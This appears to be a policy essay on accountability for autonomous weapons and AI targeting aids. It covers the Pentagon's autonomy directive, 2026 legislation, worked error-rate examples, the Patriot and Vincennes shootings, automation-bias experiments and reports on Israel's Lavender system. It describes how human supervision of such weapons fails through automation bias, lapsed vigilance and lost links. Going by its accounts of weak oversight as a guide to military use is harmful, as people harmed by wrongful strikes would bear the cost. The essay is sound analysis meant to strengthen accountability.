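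Good testing may save time. Programme officials have told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that problems found during tests contributed to delays. GAO concluded in December 2025 that better test policies could help the Pentagon deliver weapons faster, because testers could then inform development instead of reacting to it.

Lawyers then decide whether and how forces may use the weapon. The directive requires a legal review, covering both the law of war and domestic law, whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. A careful reviewer might allow a counter-drone gun at a desert base but forbid it beside an airport. Vincent reports that the first version of Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum had a deputy general counsel help coordinate a review before fielding. The corrected version dropped that line, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

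The authorised limits are the bounds on target type, area, duration and number of engagements that a commander sets before activating a weapon. Their effect on the risk can be calculated easily. The expected number of wrongful engagements is the number of harmless objects that enter the area each hour, multiplied by the hours of operation and by the share of them that the weapon misidentifies. If one harmless aircraft arrives every two hours and the gun misidentifies two in 100, a two-hour activation gives 0.5 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.02, or on average one wrongful engagement in every 50 activations. If the commander doubles the radius, which quadruples the area, and leaves the gun on for a week, the expected number is 0.5 × 4 × 168 × 0.02, or nearly seven.

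A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage if the software fails in a way that nobody measured, though it does not make the first shot any safer. A gun with a cap of 20 can make at most 20 mistaken engagements before a person has to approve more. The directive names limits on time and area, and leaves other limits to depend on the circumstances.

A commander then takes responsibility for the activation. Under the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the services must certify that operators have the right training. The directive does not require one named person to be responsible for each activation. A written order with the commander's name, the time, the limits and the known error rates would fill that gap and take only a few minutes to write.

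The crew also needs a way to stop the weapon. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off and a display of the system's status. It treats a weapon as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators break off an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But since 2023, the supervisor of a networked defence may sit far from the weapon, and Breaking Defense points out that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whether a gun keeps firing when it loses contact. Continuing to fire prevents an enemy from disarming the base by jamming the link, but stopping is safer for passing aircraft.

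Records connect all these decisions to a particular shot. The directive requires that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology and data, but it does not require a record for each target. A good record would show the sensor data, the software version, and the limits in force when the weapon fired.

Finally, crews report what went wrong, including near misses, which are more common than accidents and so can reveal a fault sooner. If a fault causes one wrongful shot in 200 activations and one near miss in 20, a base that activates the gun every night can expect a near miss within about three weeks but may wait more than six months for a wrongful shot. The reports help only if someone who reads them can suspend use of the weapon.

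### Two hours at a base

An imaginary case shows how responsibility would work. Intelligence officers warn a base commander of a drone attack between ten o'clock and midnight. The base has a gun that can find and shoot down small drones by itself, but the legal review allows it to fire only at unmanned aircraft. The commander asks a nearby airfield about its flights and learns that an air ambulance may pass at about eleven.

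The commander authorises the gun to engage objects less than three metres across that are flying towards the base below 300 metres. It may fire only within four kilometres, until midnight, and at most 20 times. A sergeant watches the screen and has a switch that stops the gun, with orders to use it when the ambulance calls. She signs the order and activates the system.

| What goes wrong | Who answers | What investigators would examine |
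|---|---|---|
| The gun hits the ambulance because the commander forgot to tell the sergeant about it | The commander | The airfield's list of flights and the written order |
| The ambulance calls, and the sergeant has a minute to stop the gun but does nothing | The sergeant, or the commander if she gave him too many other tasks | The radio recording and the duty roster |
| The gun fires at an aircraft six kilometres away | The engineer who certified that the gun would obey its limits, and the manufacturer | The settings and the software log |
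| The gun mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, a fault that the testers saw and left out of their report | The head of testing | The original test data |
| The testers reported that fault, but an official fielded the gun without any restriction or warning | The official who approved fielding | The approval file |
| A technician installed untested software that afternoon | The officer who authorised the update | The version history |
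| The gun hits a drone, and the wreckage kills someone in a house below | The commander, for her estimate of the risk to civilians | The order and the map she used |
| The gun errs in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen | The state, which owes an explanation, compensation and a correction | All of these records |

Someone can answer for an error without being punished. The commander may have judged the risk from falling wreckage correctly, and would then only have to explain her reasoning. The officer who carelessly allowed the update might lose a promotion or a command, but would probably not go to prison, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind.

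Sparrow's responsibility gap remains only in the last row of the table, where the state alone is accountable. Those who favour this approach can reply that an individual would be accountable in the other rows, and that with poor tests and no records, most of those cases would also leave only the state accountable.

### Directive 3000.09 and the order to rewrite it

Under the current American directive, the Pentagon's most senior officials would not review this gun, because it falls within the exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases. The directive calls for a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The gun would still need testing and legal review, but the official who approves fielding may be unknown to the public.

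Weapons outside the exemptions need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that trained operators understand its controls, that tests covered realistic conditions, that a legal review is complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. They must also confirm that somebody will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data or use. If a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures, it must go through both stages again.

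In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers. The weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality, and one identifiable official is responsible for skipping the senior review.

It is hard to tell how well the review works. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, so either no proposal had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the process four years later, the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon. If officials approve weapons in secret, the review may still improve their decisions, but voters cannot hold them to account for those decisions. Human Rights Watch considered the 2023 version an inadequate response to the concerns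 about accountability.

The same revision gives some evidence that rules can save time. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the earlier version was more ambiguous, and that the new one gives project managers a "green light" because they know which criteria they must meet. Scharre agreed that the old directive had not explained whom to ask or how to start. A manager who knows what evidence the reviewers want can collect it during development instead of discovering at the end that a test is missing.

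President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11. He gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue it and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. A yearly review suits a fast-changing technology, but it also gives each defence secretary a yearly chance to loosen the rules.

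Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster. He also required the AI to be reliable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The passage does not mention people abroad whom American weapons kill by mistake.

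The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the directive's existing definitions, while CSIS wants a broader definition that treats the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The broader definition would matter for accountability because the 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and so apparently leaves out free-standing software that ranks targets.

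### The Senate's draft for the 2027 defence act

Congress could put these requirements into law, so that a defence secretary could not change them alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy act that would do this (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specifies some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise the system, receive adequate data from it, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control. Forces would have to keep the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

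The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and did not write these rules to slow the department down. The Republican majority accepted a text that largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill also shows how the details can weaken a good principle.

The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but defines them only by how dangerous a failure would be, not by how much judgement each requires. It gives the review to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before a weapon is fielded. This makes it easier to identify who is responsible. It also ends the current requirement for policy and purchasing officials to agree, and leaves the decision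 with the official in charge of developing new military technology, currently Emil Michael.

Under the bill, each approval would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier released a new model every month, one approval could cover about 36 versions, although the bill separately requires tests after changes. The under secretary could temporarily waive the updated legal review, even for more than a year, for a weapon that responds to a real conflict.

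The bill as Coons and Reed introduced it would do little for the base commander's gun, because it largely exempts supervised weapons that intercept urgent or massed attacks. The Pentagon's current directive exempts such weapons only from senior review, while the bill would also exempt them from its general policy on human oversight, and therefore from its testing rules, which apply only to weapons that the policy covers. Testing of the gun would still depend on the directive, which the defence secretary is rewriting.

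Another exemption comes closer to combining speed with accountability. It would let the Pentagon use a weapon that nobody watches continuously if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and notified Congress, and if no defence committee objected within 30 days. The secretary would have to show that the weapon performs better, and elected politicians would share responsibility for the decision.

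In June the House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version that would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but would leave more to the department's discretion. Liang described the Senate text's prospects in Congress as uncertain, and it is not clear whether its provisions have survived.

### Two proposals for fast machines

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues think in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that "control" is the wrong word for what a person should exercise over a fast machine. They think "meaningful human control" assumes a robot with little autonomy and a person who manages its every move. They point out that the expert group in Geneva has already turned to another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

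The proposed alternative comes from military doctrine. In the Australian forces, command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Under "mission command", a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, a leader states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risk she will accept, and lets her subordinates decide how to achieve it. A base commander might order an autonomous system to protect a fuel store until midnight without endangering air traffic, and let it choose which drone to shoot first.

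Armies already trust lieutenants to act under mission command, which makes the comparison with machines attractive. Unlike a gun, though, a lieutenant can ask what an order means, refuse an unlawful one and face a court martial. He and his commander therefore both answer for what he does, whereas only the commander answers for what a machine does. Hepworth and colleagues partly accept this point, judging that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A commander should therefore set tighter limits for a machine than for a lieutenant.

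*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) relies less on trust and proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" for AI agents of every kind, including autonomous weapons. Existing technical systems can show that an agent had permission to open a file or send a command, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone had the authority to grant that permission. In the proposed scheme, a registry ties each AI system to an identified person or organisation. Encryption binds the system to "smart legal instruments", which are rules in both legal and machine-readable form. The software checks each act against these rules before it proceeds, and the responsible person can withdraw the system's authority at any time.

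For armed forces, the scheme includes an Accountable Officer and turns the mission plan into one of these instruments. At the base, the gun could not fire after midnight because its authority would have expired, and the log would already contain the commander's name. Programmers can easily write rules about time, height and distance, but a rule for identifying when harm to civilians would be excessive is much harder to write. A jammed link might also prevent the commander's withdrawal of authority from reaching the gun. Blycha and colleagues list military use among the limits of their scheme, and empirical validation among the open questions.

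The proposals differ mainly in how much they let the machine decide. Hepworth and colleagues would give it a purpose and some discretion, while Blycha and colleagues would give it rules it cannot break. Armed forces could use both, with a commander's purpose guiding the machine's choice among lawful targets and fixed rules setting the outer limits. Neither proposal has evidence from combat, and Hepworth and colleagues illustrate theirs with an imagined operation.

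### Gaps as a choice, and the value of trust

If all these measures are available, a government that leaves them out has chosen to have an accountability gap. Blycha and colleagues make a legal argument for this view. In the law of negligence, a person has to foresee the kind of harm that might occur, but not exactly how it will happen. When everyone knows that AI agents sometimes act unpredictably, the unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and is no longer an excuse. The base commander knew that the gun sometimes hits the wrong aircraft, and she did not need to foresee that it would hit this particular one.

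The argument has limits in war. It comes from civil law, whereas criminal courts usually require proof that the commander intended the harm or knowingly took the risk. American law also bars civil claims against the government that arise from its forces' combat activities in wartime. But Congress made that rule and could change it, which supports the claim that the gap is a choice. Sparrow's worry about fairness is harder to answer. A government can always name someone to take the blame, but this is fair only if that person had the information, time and authority to refuse.

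Proponents add that accountability makes a weapon more useful. An officer who does not know how often a weapon makes mistakes, or who will be blamed for them, may leave it switched off during an attack. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, bases trust on competence at a particular task, which tests can measure. Trump made a similar claim in NSPM-11, writing that Americans trust their military because of its "unbroken chain of command and accountability". Too much trust is also dangerous, since operators may stop checking what the machine recommends.

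*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about public trust. For this preregistered study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries in January 2026. The survey covered six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group of three, the AI either advised a person, acted with a person in the loop or acted by itself.

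Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the machine did more by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for that use. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may believe their country cannot do without a dangerous technology.

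These results fit the idea that the public will accept much military AI if people keep control over killing. They do not show that accountability increases support, because the six uses did not differ in the limits on a weapon, its records or whether anyone would answer for it. The survey also asked members of the public, not the officers who decide whether to switch a weapon on. Researchers could test the claim directly by describing the same gun to two groups of officers, telling only one group about its limits and its named commander, and asking both whether they would activate it.

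### Wide limits, changing conditions and shared blame

A commander could follow every step in the directive and still authorise almost anything. For example, a colonel can sign an order to attack "military vehicles" anywhere in a province for a month. The order specifies a target type, an area and a duration, but the directive does not limit how broad these can be. Officials should reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not define.

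One remedy is to tie the level of approval to the expected number of mistakes. A base commander might authorise up to 0.1 expected wrongful engagements per activation, and anything above that would need a general's signature. In the example, she could approve the two-hour activation, with 0.02 expected wrongful engagements, but not the week-long one, with nearly seven. This works best where someone can count the harmless traffic, as at airfields, which keep lists of flights. An army that wants wide limits on the ground would have to guess the most important figure, the number of families who will drive down a road during an offensive, because nobody keeps a list of them.

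Conditions also change after activation. If each hour brings a 5 per cent chance of an event that would make the commander withdraw her permission, such as a rescue helicopter changing course, the chance is about 10 per cent over two hours and more than 99.9 per cent over a week. Short activations therefore do more for accountability than detailed orders, because someone has to look at the situation again before renewing permission. Commanders can renew permission for a weapon at a base every two hours with little trouble. A drone behind enemy lines may have no working radio, so its permission should expire by itself. Some missions will then fail, so accountability does reduce the military effect of such weapons.

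A harder objection is that many small compromises can add up to a large increase in errors. Suppose a designer, a supplier of training data, a tester, a reviewer and a commander each accept a choice that raises the error rate by 20 per cent. These increases compound to make the error rate about two and a half times as high, though each person can truthfully say that their own part was small. Someone therefore has to answer for the total, in addition to the people named for each decision, by measuring the finished weapon's error rate and signing for it before the first activation. Otherwise, investigators will tend to blame the sergeant at the screen, who was nearest to the accident but had the least influence on the weapon.

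All of this depends on testers who are independent of the people building the weapon. According to Liang, the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds. The directive relies on that office to set standards for realistic tests, approve the test plans of major programmes and decide what data forces must collect after fielding. The Senate draft would also make it responsible for ensuring that the weapons it covers work against an enemy who adapts. If the office lost two-thirds of its staff, it could examine only a third as many weapons, or spend a third as long on each. The services run their own tests, but they are less independent because they want the weapons. The cut was only a request, since Congress sets the budget.

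Oversight already appears thin. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles.

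The officials told GAO that better access to experts would help them. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in the division that helps teach these principles, but by February 2026 it had filled only three and was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and define the responsibilities of its AI oversight office more clearly. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

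## Can people supervise decisions made in seconds?

A sergeant with a stop switch, or an officer who approves targets on a screen, protects people only if they would notice a mistake in time. If hurried checks catch most errors, a force can act quickly and still have a person who can fairly be held accountable for each strike. If the checks catch few errors, the officer's approval is little more than a formality, and the force would do better to focus on testing the weapon and setting limits on it before anyone switches it on.

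### Bias, inattention and a lost picture

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, an officer approves a wrong target even though the picture in front of her contradicts the software. In an error of omission, she misses something because no alarm sounded. They also describe what they call moral buffering, in which people follow a machine partly because they can share the blame with it afterwards.

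Loss of vigilance is a failure of attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. An officer who reviews 25 targets a day from software that errs once in 200 will encounter an error about every eight days. She may be willing to overrule the software but not be looking closely when it errs. Better software can make this problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

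A person can also be alert and sceptical but not know what is going on. Suppose an automatic defence system has handled the radar picture all morning, and an operator has to take over with 30 seconds left to decide. She doesn't know which of the twelve tracks on her screen have followed an airline route or answered a radio call, and she has no time to find out.

These failures need different remedies. A warning that the software makes mistakes may reduce automation bias, but it won't keep operators alert. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray screens to keep staff attentive, and an army could do the same with false targets. Neither measure helps an operator who has lost track of events. She needs to have followed them from the start or have enough time to catch up.

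### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry reconstructed the first shooting. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, and the transponder that should have identified it as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

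The crew could make little use of that minute. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their own communications equipment had not arrived, so they had no direct link to the headquarters that might have known about the Tornado. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

In the second case, the system mistook the Hornet for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's later account, an officer ordered the launchers readied as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired at once. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made easier by the habit of defaulting to automatic settings.

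The crews' trust was reasonable given how few friendly flights were fired on, but badly mistaken given how large a share of engagements were errors. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war and that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. If all those flights had passed a Patriot radar, two fatal mistakes would be about one in 20,000 flights. But the batteries fired on nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare misclassification produces a large share of the alarms. A crew that knows only that the system is usually right cannot see this from inside the cabin.

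### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. People, rather than an automated system, made the decision to fire. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The US Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

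In that time the crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Recordings from the ship's Aegis system showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Investigators thought that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led sailors to unconsciously distort the data. The captain of the *Sides*, a frigate nearby, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

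Aegis measured the airliner's height and speed and received its transponder code, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system could do when they say that it correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Still, the crew would have avoided the disaster by trusting the machine's readings more, whereas the Patriot crews needed to trust theirs less. The captain of the *Vincennes* also had nearly four times as long as the crew that fired on the Tornado. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to recheck the evidence, and nobody with authority on the *Vincennes* did.

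### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, having seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then offered a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

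People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with knowledge of the technology. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also switched more often when the task was harder. Some switches were towards correct advice, so these figures measure reliance rather than error.

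The results were much worse in a study where people could not check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember how it had been marked, hear a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot randomly disagreed with the participant half the time.

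In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent, worse than chance, in the second. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes. The task did not resemble real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues stress, and the participants were not soldiers. But they had unlimited time to decide, so time pressure did not cause the result.

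Soldiers have done better in more recent tests. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In only those trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, which made little difference to the comparison group.

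But the cadets were just as likely as the public to make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials analysed. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. An officer who rejects good recommendations along with bad ones is sceptical but is not checking them very well.

Dobos and colleagues found that AI labels made no measurable difference to officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. They showed 81 Australian cadets clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect. In one series, the cadets could not judge the clips well by sight, so accurate labels could have helped. The published estimates imply that they decided correctly in about nine out of ten clips when the stranger carried a rifle, but in only about three out of ten when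 he carried a camera. Accurate labels did not noticeably reduce those mistakes. However, the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and a sample of 81 may be too small to detect a moderate effect.

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no automation bias and complains that lawyers and ethicists had assumed it without evidence.

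This is a good reason to stop treating automation bias as inevitable. However, the study compared how readily people approved strikes from two sources, not whether they caught the software's errors. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also wondered whether personnel behave differently when they know researchers are watching, a fair question about any such experiment.

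### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to. People resisted wrong advice fairly well when they could compare it with something they could see, such as the shape of a wing, but followed it when the evidence was ambiguous or no longer visible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an example in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

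Motivation also affects automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine used online workers with little reason to take care. Experts can still show the bias, as the radiologists did, but an army should not assume that its officers will behave like online workers.

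Time pressure modestly increased people's reliance on AI advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in which 28 participants judged pathology images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Participants relied heavily on the advice even without time pressure.

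Advice can also change a judgement that has no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, at the civilians' expense, 30 cadets changed their answers. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive. Proportionality requires a similar judgement, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so a reviewer may defer to advice on it as well as on identification.

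An officer who looks at a tank on a live video feed is in much the same position as the West Point cadets. An officer who reads that a man's phone records indicate he is probably a militant is closer to the radiologists, or even to Holbrook's participants, because she can't tell from a photograph whether he is a militant and may not have time to open the records.

### One target every 86 seconds

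U.S. Central Command's thousand targets in 24 hours of the war with Iran averaged one every 86 seconds. Checking each target could take longer than that, because several teams can work at once. Ten teams working around the clock, for example, would each have about 14 minutes per target.

| Targets in 24 hours | One team | Ten teams | Forty teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes | 9 hours 36 minutes |
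| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 2,000 | 43 seconds | 7 minutes | 29 minutes |

Keeping ten teams on duty around the clock takes about 30 teams, if each works an eight-hour shift. The averages apply only if targets arrive evenly. If 200 of the thousand arrive in a single hour, ten teams have three minutes for each.

The real figures could be better or worse. Staff may have examined many of the targets long before the war. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Israel "banks" targets ahead of a conflict in databases that track and update thousands of them. On the day of a strike, an officer then only has to confirm that nothing has changed. That might take two minutes for a missile factory, but much longer for a building that soldiers left a year ago, because somebody has to notice that they left.

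Commanders may also have fewer people reviewing targets than before. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of what the 2,000 did was probably routine work that a computer does better. But some of them would have looked at the same target in different roles, and if it was actually a clinic, one of them might have noticed.

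### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, a program that Israel's military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. Drawing on interviews with unnamed sources, they alleged that Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war and that the army treated its output "as if it were a human decision", according to Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*. They also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

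Israel's military rejected this account, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the report of approvals within seconds was probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the problem to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. No public record shows how long the reviews took, and a few interviews can't establish what was typical. Nor does the requirement for independent examination show that analysts always met it.

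If the 20-second figure is right, lack of time did not force officers to check names that quickly. At that rate, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 14 minutes each, 37 officers could check the same list in about a month. Suitable officers are scarce in wartime, but Israel had called up some 300,000 reservists. The quality of the check matters even more than its length. If 3,700 of the names were wrong, an officer who confirmed only that each target was male would have removed any women listed by mistake but none of the men.

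### What makes a check real

Training probably helps. The West Point results fit that explanation, but Kahn and colleagues say the results cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public did, and they took the test three years later. A simple warning helps much less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an experiment on classifying images of cells, people who had received a warning misclassified 32 per cent of the cases with wrong AI advice, compared with 35 per cent for those who had not. People without any AI misclassified 4 per cent of the same cases. The warning helped more after the experimenters took the AI away. People who had received it then made fewer of the mistakes they had learned from the AI, 15 per cent against 24.

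Evidence is mixed on whether showing people the software's reasons helps. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in the software and trust in human analysts, which is an improvement only when the software is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions, mostly when they were wrong, and left people's overall accuracy about the same. A reviewer given a written explanation of why a building is a command post still needs to see the photograph.

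It may be more useful to show the evidence against the recommendation. An article in War on the Rocks warns that a system which displays a single "best" target has already removed the commander's choice by filtering out the alternatives. It proposes requiring systems to display rival hypotheses and uncertainty "even at the cost of speed". An officer who sees "command post, 70 per cent; school, 20 per cent" at least knows to look for signs of a school. Nobody seems to have tested such displays on real targeting staff.

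Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or hiding the advice until they ask for it. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance in planning healthy meals. But their own experiments suggest that thinking first helps little when people lack evidence to consider. Every participant committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

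Software can do some of the routine checks, leaving people more time for the rest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has built in automatic searches for protected sites near a proposed target. The search always includes the American military's no-strike list, but the user decides how wide an area to search, which other lists to include and how often to repeat the check. A commander in a hurry can therefore choose a narrow search, and the no-strike list may be out of date.

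The surest way to give reviewers more time is to send them fewer targets or hire more reviewers. The pathology experiment suggests that time alone would reduce reliance only a little, so reviewers would also need access to the underlying evidence and a reason to look at it. Shereshevsky argues for fewer targets on separate grounds. The law permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and armies used to leave many alone because they could not find them all. If software generates fifty targets a day where analysts once found a hundred a year, that restraint disappears even if every strike is lawful. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany suggest, among other options, allowing software-assisted strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets. He notes that someone would have to define a high-value target, and that an enemy might respond by hiding among civilians.

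Finally, a reviewer has to be able to refuse. The Patriot crews had formal authority to hold fire, but their training pushed them toward firing. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is some of the best evidence that accountability itself improves a check, although the participants were students, not soldiers. It also suggests that it matters what people are held accountable for. That is a further objection to rules like Hegseth's for counter-drone weapons, which require officials to report every refusal.

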